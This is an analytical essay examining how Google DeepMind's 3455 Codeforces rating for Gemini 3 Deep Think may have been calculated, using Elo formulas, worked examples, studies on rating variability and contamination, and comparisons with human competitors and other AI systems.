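At the best *r*, the slope of this function is zero. When *r* rises by a small amount, ln *pi* grows at the rate (ln 10/400)·(1 − pi), and ln(1 − *pi*) shrinks at the rate (ln 10/400)·pi. Each problem therefore contributes (ln 10/400)·(yi − pi) to the slope, whether the model solved it or not. The slope is zero when

Σ yi = Σ pi.

The left side is the number of problems the model solved, and the right side is the number a model with rating *r* should solve. The estimate is the value of *r* that makes the two sides equal.

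The problems' ratings determine the expected number of solutions in this equation, but the left side is just the number of problems solved. For a given set of problems, a model's rating therefore depends only on how many it solved. Two models that each solve 200 problems from the same set get the same rating, even if one of them solved harder problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* presents its ratings as rewarding success on harder problems more than success on easier ones, but this is true only when models face different sets of problems.

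In a rank-based estimate, it matters which problems a model solves, because harder problems carry more points. In one Division 2 round, the model tested by Yang and colleagues solved only the first, second and last of the six problems. The last problem earned the model 2825 of its 4061 points and put it 20th among 11,032. In a problem-based estimate, solving the third problem instead would have counted the same.

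If a model solves everything, the count on the left side equals the number of problems, and the expected number on the right can approach it but never reach it. The estimate then grows without limit. To prevent this, *LiveCodeBench Pro* starts from a prior, an assumption about the model's rating before any results are in. The prior is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it changes the condition to

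Σ yi − Σ pi = 173.7 · (r − μ) / σ²,

where 173.7 is 400/ln 10. A model with a rating above μ now has to solve somewhat more problems than the formula alone would require. The requirement increases with the distance from μ, so even a perfect score leads to a finite rating. When there are many solved and many unsolved problems near the model's level, the prior has little influence.

### Which method fits Google's description?

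Google DeepMind's description fits a problem-based estimate better. It gives a number of problems but no number of rounds. A single attempt at each problem also provides the yes-or-no results this method needs.

The best clue to Google's method is that it left out every problem that clist.by rates at 1500 or lower. This would be an odd choice for a rank-based estimate, because the model would lose the points for the easy problems in each round, which nearly all of its strong human competitors have, and its place in the standings would mean little. Leaving these problems out has almost no effect on a problem-based estimate. A solver rated 3455 should fail a problem rated 1500 about once in 77,000 attempts, so results on such problems barely help distinguish a rating of 3455 from one of 3000.

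Google also says it used all the contests in its period, which would include those for the lower divisions. With a cap like the one in the Nvidia results, an average over so many contests with weak competitors could not come near 3455.

This is still an inference, because Google could instead have credited Deep Think with the easy problems, calculated its place in each round and used an equation without a cap. The rest of this section assumes a problem-based estimate.

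### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses an invented set of 222 problems: 150 rated 2000, 40 rated 2800, 20 rated 3200 and 12 rated 3500. The table shows the formula's predictions for a solver rated 3455. The last column is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the problems in each group, where *p* is the chance of solving one of them.

| Problem rating | Problems | Chance of solving each | Expected solutions | Sum of p(1 − p) |
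|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 150 | 99.98% | 149.97 | 0.0 |
| 2800 | 40 | 97.7% | 39.10 | 0.9 |
| 3200 | 20 | 81.3% | 16.25 | 3.0 |
| 3500 | 12 | 43.6% | 5.23 | 3.0 |
| All | 222 | | 210.55 | 6.9 |

The solver should solve about 210 of the 222 problems. More than half of the expected failures are among the 12 hardest problems, and none are among the 150 easiest.

The last column measures how much luck is involved. If a solver with a fixed rating could take the test again and again, the number of solutions would vary with a standard deviation of √6.9, or about 2.6 problems. The same sum determines how much each problem is worth: one more solution raises the estimate by 173.7/6.9, or about 25 points. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the rating,

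173.7 / √( Σ pi(1 − pi) ) ≈ 66 points.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* calculates its standard errors from the curvature of *L*(*r*) at the peak, with an extra term for the prior. Without that term, its method reduces to this formula. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from about 3325 to 3585. This is less than half as wide as the interval Zhou and colleagues gave for OpenDeepThink on 73 problems.

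The value of one more solution is not constant. It rises as the unsolved problems run out:

| Problems solved out of 222 | Estimated rating, without a prior |
|---|---|
| 200 | 3235 |
| 205 | 3330 |
| 210 | 3441 |
| 215 | 3584 |
| 220 | 3847 |
| 221 | 3976 |
| 222 | no finite rating |

Going from 205 to 210 solutions adds 111 points to the rating, while going from 215 to 220 adds 263. No whole number of solutions gives exactly 3455 on this set, since 210 solutions give 3441 and 211 give about 3467.

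A prior would change the bottom of the table much more than the middle. A prior with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 500 (also invented) would give 3410 instead of 3441 for 210 solutions, and 3883 for a perfect score. Raising the standard deviation to 1000 would give 4118 for a perfect score, a 235-point difference that comes entirely from the prior.

Most of the 222 problems therefore provide hardly any information about a solver at this level, and the estimate depends mainly on a few dozen hard ones. The 32 problems rated 3200 or 3500 make up a seventh of the set but contribute 87% of the sum in the last column of the first table. Without the 150 problems rated 2000, the standard error would still be 66 points. If the two hardest groups had half as many problems instead, it would be about 88.

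Because the method counts only how many problems were solved, failing a problem rated 2000 lowers the estimate by about 25 points, the same as failing one rated 3500. Under the formula, a solver rated 3455 should fail a problem rated 2000 about once in 4,300 attempts. Language models seem less consistent than that. Wang and colleagues found that their model sometimes solved very difficult problems but got stuck on relatively easy ones in the same contest. If Deep Think misread four easy problem statements, its estimate would drop by about 100 points, even if it did just as well on the hardest problems.

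### Errors and limits in the problem ratings

The standard error of 66 points assumes that the problems' ratings are correct and covers only the luck of solving or failing them. At the top of the scale, few people solve each problem, and some of the ratings look doubtful. *How did codeforces calculate the difficulty of the problems?* (Remosk, 2023) gives the example of problem 1603F, which is officially rated 2700 even though only three strong programmers solved it, two of them Legendary Grandmasters.

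Suppose one of the 12 hardest problems in the invented set were mistakenly rated 2700. The formula would then give a solver rated 3455 a 99% chance of solving it instead of 44%. The expected number of solutions would rise by about 0.55, and the rating estimated from the same results would fall by about 14 points. One such error would have little effect, but several in the same direction would shift the rating by as much as the standard error.

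The official scale's upper limit of 3500 can only push the estimated rating down. If the 12 top-rated problems in the invented set really deserved 3800, a solver with a true rating of 3455 would be expected to solve only one or two of them instead of five, and about 207 problems in total. A calculation using the official ratings would then give about 3367, almost 90 points too low.

The same limit also gives too little credit for solving the hardest problems. With 210 solutions, the estimate is 3441 if the 12 hardest problems are rated 3500 and 3574 if they are rated 3800. This 133-point difference is twice the standard error. If Google DeepMind took its problem ratings from clist.by, which has no such limit, the official limit did not lower Deep Think's rating.

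## How far could the figure move under a different test?

Besides errors in problem ratings, the same model can get a different rating depending on which contests the test uses, the number of attempts and the number of runs. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) found differences of up to 394 points from submission order, 1,122 from contest division and 349 from chance variation between runs.

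Zheng and colleagues began with 79 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, which had 571 problems. Some problems accept many outputs, so a judge needs a program, called a verifier, to check each answer. They had a language model write the verifiers and excluded 111 problems that they could not verify. They kept only complete contests, which left 37 contests with 260 problems. Codeforces does not release its full hidden tests, so a language model wrote difficult inputs, and the correct outputs came from the official solutions. This produced 13,691 tests, about 53 per problem.

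The five models were DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's o4-mini, all with reasoning switched on. Zheng and colleagues inserted each model into the human standings and used the same equation as *CodeElo*. Each of the three experiments used eight contests, two from each division.

### Order, division and luck

The order in which a model submits its programs affects its score because Codeforces deducts 50 points for each wrong submission before the first correct one. Suppose a model writes nine programs for a 500-point problem and one is correct. It earns nearly all 500 points if it submits that program first, but only the minimum of 150 if it submits it last.

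Zheng and colleagues compared these two extremes. The largest gap was 394 points, for Qwen3 235B in a single Division 2 round, and the largest gaps for three other models were between 236 and 320 points. Typical gaps were much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average gap rose from 17 points to 70 as the number of programs per problem increased from three to nine.

The choice of division had a bigger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 fell from 2388.5 in Division 1 to 1500.5 in Division 4, and MiniMax-M2 fell from 2054 to the same 1500.5. Two models are unlikely to get identical averages by chance. That average is also close to the ratings of 1503 and 1522 that Wang and colleagues report for first place in Division 4, so the cap described earlier probably applies here too, which would mean that much of the drop comes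 from the method.

DeepSeek's 948 is far below the cap, so the cap does not explain it. A model that performs at 2070 in Division 2 should solve nearly everything in Division 4. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the result. A faulty verifier may have rejected correct programs, but the only judging fault they discuss is incomplete tests that accept wrong programs.

The method also fails for a model in last place. The equation gives it no finite rating, because every human would have to be certain to finish ahead of it, so any number reported for last place comes from a lower limit somewhere in the calculation. MiniMax-M2's two Division 1 ratings had an average of 2054 and a standard deviation of 1352, so the ratings were about 3010 and 1098. DeepSeek v3.1 also got 1098 in one of those rounds, so 1098 is probably the rating the calculation gives any model that solves nothing there.

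Solving a single problem can greatly change a model's rating for a contest. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in its first run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points. A difference of that size in one contest changes an eight-contest average by about 170 points. MiniMax-M2 had the largest difference between runs, with averages of 1832, 1503 and 1483. Two such changes in the same direction would nearly account for the 349-point gap between its highest and lowest averages. Kimi K2's averages for its three runs were within 29 points of each other.

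These results show that a rating from a few contests can be badly wrong, but they are less useful for predicting how much another model's rating would move. With only two contests per division, one unusual round can dominate the result. All five models are also much weaker than Deep Think, so they hit the lower limit in hard rounds where Deep Think probably would not. The paper's contest counts by division also add up to 35 instead of 37.

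### Applying the findings to Google's test

The order of submissions cannot have affected the 3455 rating, because Google DeepMind allowed only one attempt per problem.

Google also used every contest from April to October 2025, so it could not pick only those that suited its model. *CodeElo*, by contrast, left out Division 1 contests because most of the models it tested struggled with even their easiest problems. Google still chose the months and the minimum problem rating of 1500. Zheng and colleagues found 571 problems in eight months, which is equivalent to about 500 in Google's seven. Google kept 222, so the minimum rating probably removed around half.

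Under the Elo formula, leaving out such easy problems hardly changes the rating, but a language model can still misread one. If Deep Think had failed 1% of 250 easy problems, adding them to the invented problem set from the previous section would lower its rating by about 60 points. A test of only hard problems would not reveal this weakness.

The rating could also change if the test were repeated, since Google apparently ran each problem only once. A repeat on the same problems would probably vary by less than the standard error of 66 points for the invented set, which treats each result as the toss of a weighted coin. Suppose Deep Think has a 44% chance of solving each of the 12 hardest problems. The number it solves would then vary by about 1.7 from run to run, which is worth roughly 43 points. If it always solves the same five and fails the other seven, a repeat would change nothing.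 A new set of 222 problems could still give a different rating, because the model might have learned the key ideas for more or fewer of them.

Zheng and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure for submission order and contest selection, and running the test several times. Google could have followed the second recommendation by running the test again and publishing both results.

### One model, several ratings

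DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, has at least three Codeforces ratings. According to Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek first reported 2029 and later 1530 for the same version. They cite the gap of almost 500 points as an example of how undisclosed test settings can affect a rating. DeepSeek's later results table, as hosted by Nvidia, labels the 1530 "Codeforces-Div1", so that test used Division 1 contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* gives the model 1442, using a different set of problems and a problem-based estimate.

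The lower rating in Division 1 is compatible with the results for Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2, which did better there than in Division 4, because the cap does not limit strong models in Division 1 and weaker models often solve nothing there.

OpenAI's o4-mini has an even wider gap. *LiveCodeBench Pro* rates its high-effort version at 2116 without tools and cites reports of more than 2700 with a terminal and web search. Tools probably explain part of the difference of almost 600 points, but not necessarily all of it, because the two figures come from different tests. With a terminal, a model can run its program on small cases and check the output against a slow but obviously correct solution. Google's 3455 was also measured without tools, and Deep Think might well do better if it could run code.

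Even a single test contains large differences. These are four of the 51 rounds in which Wang and colleagues rated Nemotron-Cascade-14B, a small Nvidia model:

| Round | Problems solved | Place | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1015, open to all | 5 | 186th of 11,206 | 2631 |
| 1028, Division 1 | 2 | 135th of 956 | 2673 |
| 1028, Division 2 | 4 | 5th of 18,314 | 2018 |
| 1024, Division 1 | 0 | 857th of 857 | 938 |

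The Division 1 and Division 2 versions of Round 1028 are paired, and paired rounds normally share several problems. The model solved four problems and came fifth in Division 2, but its rating there was 655 points lower than in Division 1, where it solved two problems and came 135th. In Round 1024, the model had eight attempts at each problem and solved none. Its 938 for that round is a last-place rating, which the equation cannot produce by itself.

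For Gemini 3 Pro, the differences are smaller, with three ratings spanning 269 points. Google's test gave it 2512, and the LiveCodeBench Pro rating that Google lists is 2439. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on Codeforces*, a page that collects published results, shows 2708 but does not describe the test. The result from Google's test is near the lower end of this range, so there is no sign that the test produced an unusually high rating for this model.

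The gains cited earlier put Deep Think at about 3298 on LiveCodeBench Pro, 157 points below Google's figure. A gap of this size is not surprising, because that benchmark also draws on contests other than Codeforces, and a single problem near the top of the scale can change a rating by 25 points or more. At 3298, though, Deep Think would rank below several humans whom it appears to beat at 3455.

### Were the problems in the training data?

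Contamination could raise a model's rating without improving its problem solving. A model trained on a published solution to a hard problem may recall the key idea, which is much easier than finding it. On the invented problem set, five recalled solutions could raise a model's total from 205 solved problems to 210, which adds 111 points to its rating.

The official dates suggest that this did not happen during the main training of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's model card lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, at least two months before the first contest in the test. The dates are less clear for the February 2026 upgrade of Deep Think, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model's card lists no cutoff of its own and refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data. Deep Think's evaluation document lists no cutoff either.

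Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), written for the European Union, covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asked for the latest date on which it collected training data, Google gave the January 2025 knowledge cutoff and added that it may periodically update models after this date. It did not say whether any update included material from April to October 2025.

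A knowledge cutoff usually refers to the text used in a model's initial training. Reinforcement learning comes later and can use newer problems, including ones from programming contests. The Gemini 3 Pro model card mentions reinforcement learning on problem-solving data but gives no dates for it. Google also trains on some conversations with its Gemini app, so a contestant who pasted a problem into the app in 2025 could have added it to the training data. The published cutoff therefore does not rule out that Deep Think had seen the test problems, though none of this shows that it had.

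OpenAI took more explicit precautions in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), testing its o3 model on Division 1 contests from late 2023 and 2024, all held after the model's training data cutoff. It also searched the training data using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This can find reworded copies of a problem that an exact text search would miss. Google has not reported such a check for the 222 problems.

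*LiveCodeBench Pro* tries to prevent contamination by collecting problems during live contests, before accepted solutions or discussions appear online. This works for models that already exist at that point, but a model trained a year later may have had the problems and their solutions in its training data.

Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. If it solved 80% of the older problems rated 3000 but only 40% of the newer ones with the same rating, memorization would be a likely explanation. Making this comparison for Deep Think would require a reliable cutoff date and results for individual problems, and Google has published neither.

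### When human contestants use AI

Human contestants' use of AI can also affect the test, because a problem's rating depends on how many people solve it. When contestants submit AI-written solutions to problems they could not have solved themselves, those problems get lower ratings than they should, and a model that solves them gets less credit. In a Codeforces discussion of problem ratings, one user complained that they could no longer be accurate because of massive cheating.

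Imagine a field of 1,000 contestants, all rated 2000. The method that chenmark and yj12 published gives these ratings for two problems:

| Honest solvers | Solvers with AI help | Rating without the help | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 2241 | 2147 |
| 10 | 10 | 2798 | 2676 |

Ten people using AI are enough to lower the harder problem's rating by 122 points. The effect shrinks if they keep using AI, because their ratings rise and the formula then gives them a higher chance of solving hard problems. But in the meantime honest contestants lose rating points, which also lowers the ratings of the problems they solve.

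AI helps with some problems more than others. In September 2024, the Codeforces user Dominater069 tested o1-mini, then a new OpenAI reasoning model, and found that it did well on standard techniques and on most of the easiest Division 2 problems, but struggled with problems that require several unfamiliar steps. In a follow-up comment, Dominater069 listed one attempt at each of eight problems. The model solved four, rated 1400, 1500, 1700 and 1800, but failed both of the problems rated 1200. Contestants using such a model would have lowered the ratings of some fairly hard problems without changing those of easier ones.

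By spring 2025, the available models were stronger but still struggled with the hardest problems. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high solved 53.5% of problems rated from 2000 to 3000 and none above 3000. Contestants who used it would therefore have had little effect on the ratings of the hardest problems, which matter most for a model near 3455. Better models appeared later in the year, so AI use may have affected problem ratings more in the October rounds than in the April ones.

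In the invented problem set, if AI help lowered the ratings of the 40 problems at 2800 by 100 points and left the others unchanged, Deep Think's estimated rating would fall by about 10 points. It would fall by 100 if every problem's rating dropped by 100. A rank-based estimate would also fall, because low-rated contestants who used AI help to finish ahead of the model would make its place look worse.

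Problem setters have also reacted to AI. Dominater069 urged them to write problems that o1-mini could not solve, and one commenter replied that setters already rejected easy Division 2 problems if ChatGPT could solve them. Another said coordinators had changed a problem in a recent round because o1-mini could solve it. If this continued in 2025, Google's test contained problems chosen partly because earlier models failed them, and the set would be harder for AI than you would expect from its human-based ratings. Rounds from before ChatGPT would avoid this bias, but their solutions have been online for years and are much more likely to be in the training data.

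## Which human programmers rate higher, and is the comparison fair?

In February 2026, readers looked up where Deep Think's 3455 would fall on the Codeforces list of active users and named seven people above it: Benq, ecnerwala, jiangly, VivaciousAubergine, Kevin114514, tourist and strapple. Google's announcement does not rank Deep Think among human competitors.

Data from ten weeks later largely agree. On 23 April 2026, six of the seven were above 3455 on Codeforces, as were turmax and ksun48. ecnerwala was missing from the top ten, so he had either dropped below 3413 or been removed from the list for inactivity. After a large round on 25 April, only six people were above 3455, and a month later there were seven, two of whom were new. A dash in the table means the person was not in the top ten that day.

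| Competitor | 23 April | 26 April | 26 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benq | 3792 | 3792 | 3792 |
| VivaciousAubergine | 3647 | 3647 | 3647 |
| Kevin114514 | 3603 | 3603 | 3574 |
| jiangly | 3583 | 3583 | 3631 |
| turmax | 3559 | – | 3378 |
| tourist | 3541 | 3470 | 3428 |
| strapple | 3515 | 3515 | 3515 |
| ksun48 | 3461 | – | – |
| Radewoosh | – | 3415 | 3461 |
| maroonrk | – | – | 3521 |
| **Number above 3455** | **8** | **6** | **7** |

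Tourist lost 71 points in three days and was below Deep Think's 3455 by late May. The ratings of Benq, VivaciousAubergine and strapple did not change, so they probably entered no rated rounds in those weeks.

Codeforces drops people from its rating list after six months without a rated contest. Kirill020708, a Codeforces user, once asked why tourist led the list with 3727 when Benq was rated 3783. Commenters answered that Benq had not competed since January. If the three people whose ratings did not change entered no rated contests for six months, the number of people listed above 3455 would fall by three even if nobody had become weaker.

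With seven people rated higher, Deep Think would be eighth, but its rating is too uncertain to give it an exact place. For the invented problem set used earlier, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 3325 to 3585. On the 23 April list, a rating of 3585 would be fourth, and 3325 would be outside the top ten.

### Current ratings and peaks

Several people once had much higher ratings than they have now. A Division 1 round on 30 August 2024 took tourist from 3947 to 4009 (MikeMirzayanov, 2024). In January 2025, jiangly became the second person to reach 4000 (warmingcium, 2025). By late May 2026, tourist was 581 points below his peak and jiangly was at least 369 below his.

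The Elo formula gives a contestant rated 4009 a 96% chance of finishing ahead of one rated 3455. But a rating only measures skill relative to the people competing at the time, so tourist in 2024 would not necessarily have beaten Deep Think 96% of the time. Google's figure of 3455 depends on how hard the human field of April to October 2025 found the problems. If the scale has drifted since 2024, the two ratings are not directly comparable.

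A peak rating also partly reflects luck, because ratings fluctuate. When tourist passed 3900, one Codeforces commenter called ratings that high extremely volatile. Top contestants have so few opponents rated close to them that a difference of one place in the standings can change their rating a lot. Google published a single figure for Deep Think, apparently from one run, so a person's current rating is a fairer comparison than their best ever. Even when tourist set the record, only nine active people were rated above 3455.

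### Contest conditions and test conditions

Human contestants and Deep Think worked under different rules. Google DeepMind mentions a single attempt per problem but no clock, penalties or human standings.

| Condition | In a rated round | In Google's test | Who gains from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Two to three hours for all the problems together | No limit published | Model |
| Order | Contestants decide what to attempt and what to leave | One attempt at every problem | Model |
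| Wrong submissions | Cost points, but contestants can try again | No second try | Person |
| Feedback | Contestants run their code and see whether it passes the pretests | None | Person |
| Fatigue | Builds up during the round | None | Model |
| Rating history | Many rounds, with the latest counting most | One set of 222 problems | Neither consistently |

The time limit matters most for the last problems in a round, because even a strong contestant must first spend time solving the easy ones. Google left the easiest problems out of its test. Even a two-hour limit would restrict a model less than a person, because separate copies of the model can work on all the problems at once.

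Choosing the order of problems helps a contestant only because time is short. Someone who spends an hour on a problem and fails has an hour less for the others. Deep Think had an attempt at each problem, so failing one did not reduce its chances on the next.

Resubmission helps people because a problem solved on the third try still counts as solved, and the problem's rating reflects this. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a certain kind of problem with one program, a second, independent try would raise its chance to 75%, which is worth 191 rating points on problems of that kind. The real gain would be smaller if the model tended to repeat its mistakes, or larger if it could learn from the verdict.

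Feedback also gives human contestants an advantage over Deep Think, which could not test its program and submitted only once, so the verdict could not help it.

Fatigue affects human programmers but not a model. Google's 222 problems came from seven months of contests, and a model works on the last problem in the same state as the first.

It is less clear whether having a rating history helps or hurts humans in this comparison. Top programmers have to repeat their success, since one bad round can lower their rating by 70 points or more. But they can skip rounds and keep a high rating for months, while Google's test covered every contest in its period. Human ratings also fluctuate, so the people above a given rating on any one day will include some who have recently been lucky.

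### An instant solver in the human standings

In December 2024, just after OpenAI reported a rating of 2727 for its o3 model, the Codeforces user raoxj examined how much speed could affect such a rating. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, raoxj (2024) asked how hard the problems would have to be for a very fast solver to reach 2727.

OpenAI had published little about its method. In a passage that sberens quoted on Codeforces, OpenAI said that for an earlier test it had simulated contests, closely matched the competition rules and allowed ten submissions. raoxj assumed that o3's rating came from a similar simulation.

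The argument is based on the scoring rule that a problem is worth fewer points the later it is solved. Human contestants usually solve a problem at their own level in the second half of a round, when it is worth between 52% and 76% of its initial points. A model that solves the same problem in the first minute can therefore reach a given score with fewer or easier problems.

raoxj took the eight most recent rounds that were open to Division 1 contestants and looked up the score of the person whose performance rating was closest to 2727. The imagined model solves problems in order of difficulty, each within the first minute and at the first attempt. raoxj then worked out how far down the list it has to get to match that score. For example, if the first two problems bring 1500 points together, the third is worth 1500 and the target is 2400, the model has to solve the first two every time and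 the third 60% of the time.

| Round | Target score | Last problem needed | Its rating | Chance needed | Chance needed with one wrong submission per problem | Rating implied by the Elo formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Round 28, combined | 5984 | F | not given | 61.7% | 76.7% | |
| Round 990, Division 1 | 2492 | C | 2100 | 82.8% | 92.8% | 2373 |
| Rayan (Round 989), combined | 7252 | F1 | 2500 | 50.1% | 65.1% | 2501 |
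| CodeTon Round 9, combined | 7973 | E | 2200 | 71.7% | 82.7% | 2361 |
| Refact.ai Match 1 (Round 985), combined | 9801 | F | 2500 | 43.3% | 53.3% | 2453 |
| Global Round 27, combined | 5917 | F | 2500 | 29.6% | 43% | 2350 |
| Round 980, Division 1 | 2532 | C | 2400 | 68.6% | 78.8% | 2536 |
| Round 975, Division 1 | 3120 | D | 2200 | 74.7% | 88% | 2388 |

In the three Division 1-only rounds, the model needs a good chance of solving problems rated 2100 to 2400 but never has to solve one rated 2700. raoxj concluded that a performance of 2727 could reflect the reasoning skill of a contestant rated around 2200 to 2300, but still called the result extremely impressive.

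That conclusion looks somewhat too low. The last column, an addition to raoxj's table, applies the Elo formula to the chance needed on the last problem. For example, a solver who succeeds 82.8% of the time on problems rated 2100 has a rating of 2373. The average over the seven rounds is about 2420, roughly 300 points below 2727. This gap agrees with the 200 to 300 points that *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes to the assumption of infinite typing speed. If the model makes one wrong submission per problem, the average rises to about 2540 and the gap shrinks to about 190 points.

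The percentages also imply time limits. Suppose the model solves every problem but the last in the first minute and needs longer for the last one. In the Division 1 rounds, it must then earn 69% to 83% of the last problem's points, so it has between a third and two thirds of the round to solve it. In three of the combined rounds, the required share is below 52%, so a solution in the final minute would be enough.

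Accuracy matters as well as speed. A commenter under raoxj's post compared Codeforces with AtCoder, a Japanese contest site that penalizes wrong submissions less. A model that needed hundreds of attempts would do better on AtCoder, while one that was nearly always right on the first try would do better on Codeforces and might finish ahead of people who had solved one more problem.

raoxj's analysis applies to rank-based estimates, where the model gets points and takes a place in the standings. If Google used a problem-based estimate, as seems likely, Deep Think received no points for speed. It could still have gained from having no clock, because the problem ratings come from people who had one.

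### Extra time in a problem-based estimate

In a hypothetical contest, all 100 contestants are rated 3000, and half of them would solve the final problem if they got to it. Only 40 have time to try it, and 20 solve it. The formula then gives the problem a rating of 3241, although the rating would have been 3000 if everyone had reached the problem.

Suppose a solver who is no better than these contestants attempts many problems like this one without a contest clock. The solver gets to every problem and solves half of them, so a problem-based estimate gives a rating of 3241. If the extra time also raises the success rate from a half to three quarters, the estimate becomes 3432. In total, the extra time has added more than 400 points to the solver's rating, even though the solver knows no more than the contestants.

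These numbers are invented, and the effect hardly exists for early problems, which everyone reaches. But a rating near 3455 depends mainly on the hardest problems, which usually come last. raoxj suspected the same distortion in combined rounds, where a problem may be rated higher as F than it would be as C in a Division 1 round.

Another commenter under the post argued that an average "yellow" contestant, roughly at master level, would probably also perform at 2700 if given a week for a two- or three-hour contest, with the solving times scaled down to match. Nobody has run this experiment, but it would be a good way to measure how much human ratings depend on time pressure.

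### Stricter rules and the value of speed

Other readers thought the comparison understated Deep Think's ability. One of them, dhuamanilu, found the 3455 rating more impressive because the model could not run code. Few human contestants would want to submit a long program without compiling it first, and even fewer would accept having only one try.

This is a good reply to the charge that Google made the test easy. It is a weaker argument that the rating is too low, because the model can do a great deal of hidden search, without a time limit, before its single submission. Google hasn't published enough detail to tell whether the unlimited time raises the rating more than the single attempt lowers it.

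Another reply is that speed is part of the skill. *The Reason You are Bad at Codeforces* (2024), a competitor's essay hosted by Purdue University, divides competitive programming into three abilities: finding the non-obvious properties of a problem, applying known algorithms and data structures, and coding and debugging quickly. On this view, a model that writes a correct program in a minute deserves credit for its speed, just as a fast human does.

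Google has not said how long Deep Think took, so the 3455 rating doesn't show whether it was faster or slower than a person. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes another AI system that worked under the human limits on time, internet access and submissions. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, that system scored 535.4 against the best human's 498.27.

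For Codeforces tests, raoxj suggested limiting the model's speed, as organisers did in matches between people and AI in the video games StarCraft 2 and Dota 2. They capped how many actions the AI could take per minute, or how quickly it could react, so that it had to win by strategy. In a programming contest, the model could get a few minutes instead of two or three hours, and its solving times would be scaled up to the length of the round before the points are calculated. If the model had ten minutes, for example, a problem it solved after five would earn as much as one that a person solved halfway through the contest.

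## How does 3455 compare with other AI ratings on Codeforces?

By September 2026, developers had published several AI ratings above 3455. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) repeated Google's test on 222 problems with a system of many cooperating AI agents. The system reached 3918 without code execution and 4263 with it. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 3471 for a new model, using its own test.

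Most published ratings come from different tests, so the table below lists the conditions next to each figure. The oldest results are from DeepMind (2022) and Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023). The Codeforces user Chilli worked out a rating for AlphaCode 2. OpenAI's figures are from *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* and its technical report on GPT-4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rates models from three companies.

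| System | Published | Rating or percentile | Contests used | Submissions per problem | Tools | Computed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 2022 | top 54% | 10 contests | 10 | code execution | DeepMind |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 392 | 10 contests | 10 | not stated | OpenAI |
| AlphaCode 2 | December 2023 | top 15%; about 1630 | 12 contests, 11 of them Division 2 | 10 | code execution | Google DeepMind; rating by Chilli |
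| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 808 | Division 1, late 2023 and 2024 | 10 | not stated | OpenAI |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | same | 10 | none | OpenAI |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | same | 10 | code execution | OpenAI |
| o1-ioi | September 2024 | 1807; 2214 with selection | same | 10 | code execution | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2029, later 1530 | Division 1 for the later figure | not stated | not stated | DeepSeek |
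| o3 | 2025 | 2724 | same as o1 | 10 | code execution | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2352 | 222 problems, April–October 2025 | 1 | none | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 2512 | same 222 | 1 | none | Google DeepMind |
| **Gemini 3 Deep Think** | February 2026 | **3455** | same 222 | 1 | none | Google DeepMind |
| OpenDeepThink, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 3256 | 73 problems | 1 | none | Zhou and colleagues |
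| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 3052 | 14 Division 1 contests, May–November 2025 | 10 | not stated | DeepSeek |
| GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | 3168 | same 14 | 10 | not stated | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 3206 | same 14 | 10 | not stated | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3471 | DeepSeek's internal test | not stated | not stated | DeepSeek |
| Stellar Colosseum, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | September 2026 | 3918 | 222 problems, April–October 2025 | 1 | none | Lin and colleagues |
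| The same with code execution | September 2026 | 4263 | same 222 | 1 | code execution | Lin and colleagues |

GPT-4's rating of 392 looks low next to AlphaCode's result from the year before. OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the ratings. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations, and each of those counted as a rating of 0.

### What changed between the systems

According to *competitive coder*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, AlphaCode wrote a million programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the sample tests, which left thousands. A second model then wrote 50 new inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that printed the same outputs on them. It submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups. Two programs from the same group would probably pass or fail together, so submitting both would waste an attempt.

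AlphaCode 2 kept this procedure but used much better models. Google DeepMind started from Gemini Pro and trained it further on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human-written programs. The sample tests removed about 95% of the million candidates, leaving 50,000 per problem on average. After the grouping, another model estimated each program's chance of being correct and picked the best one from each of the ten largest groups. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 programs per problem to match what the original achieved with a million.

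OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought and train it to run its code and fix mistakes. Codeforces ratings rose from 808 for GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, to 1258 for o1-preview and 1673 for o1.

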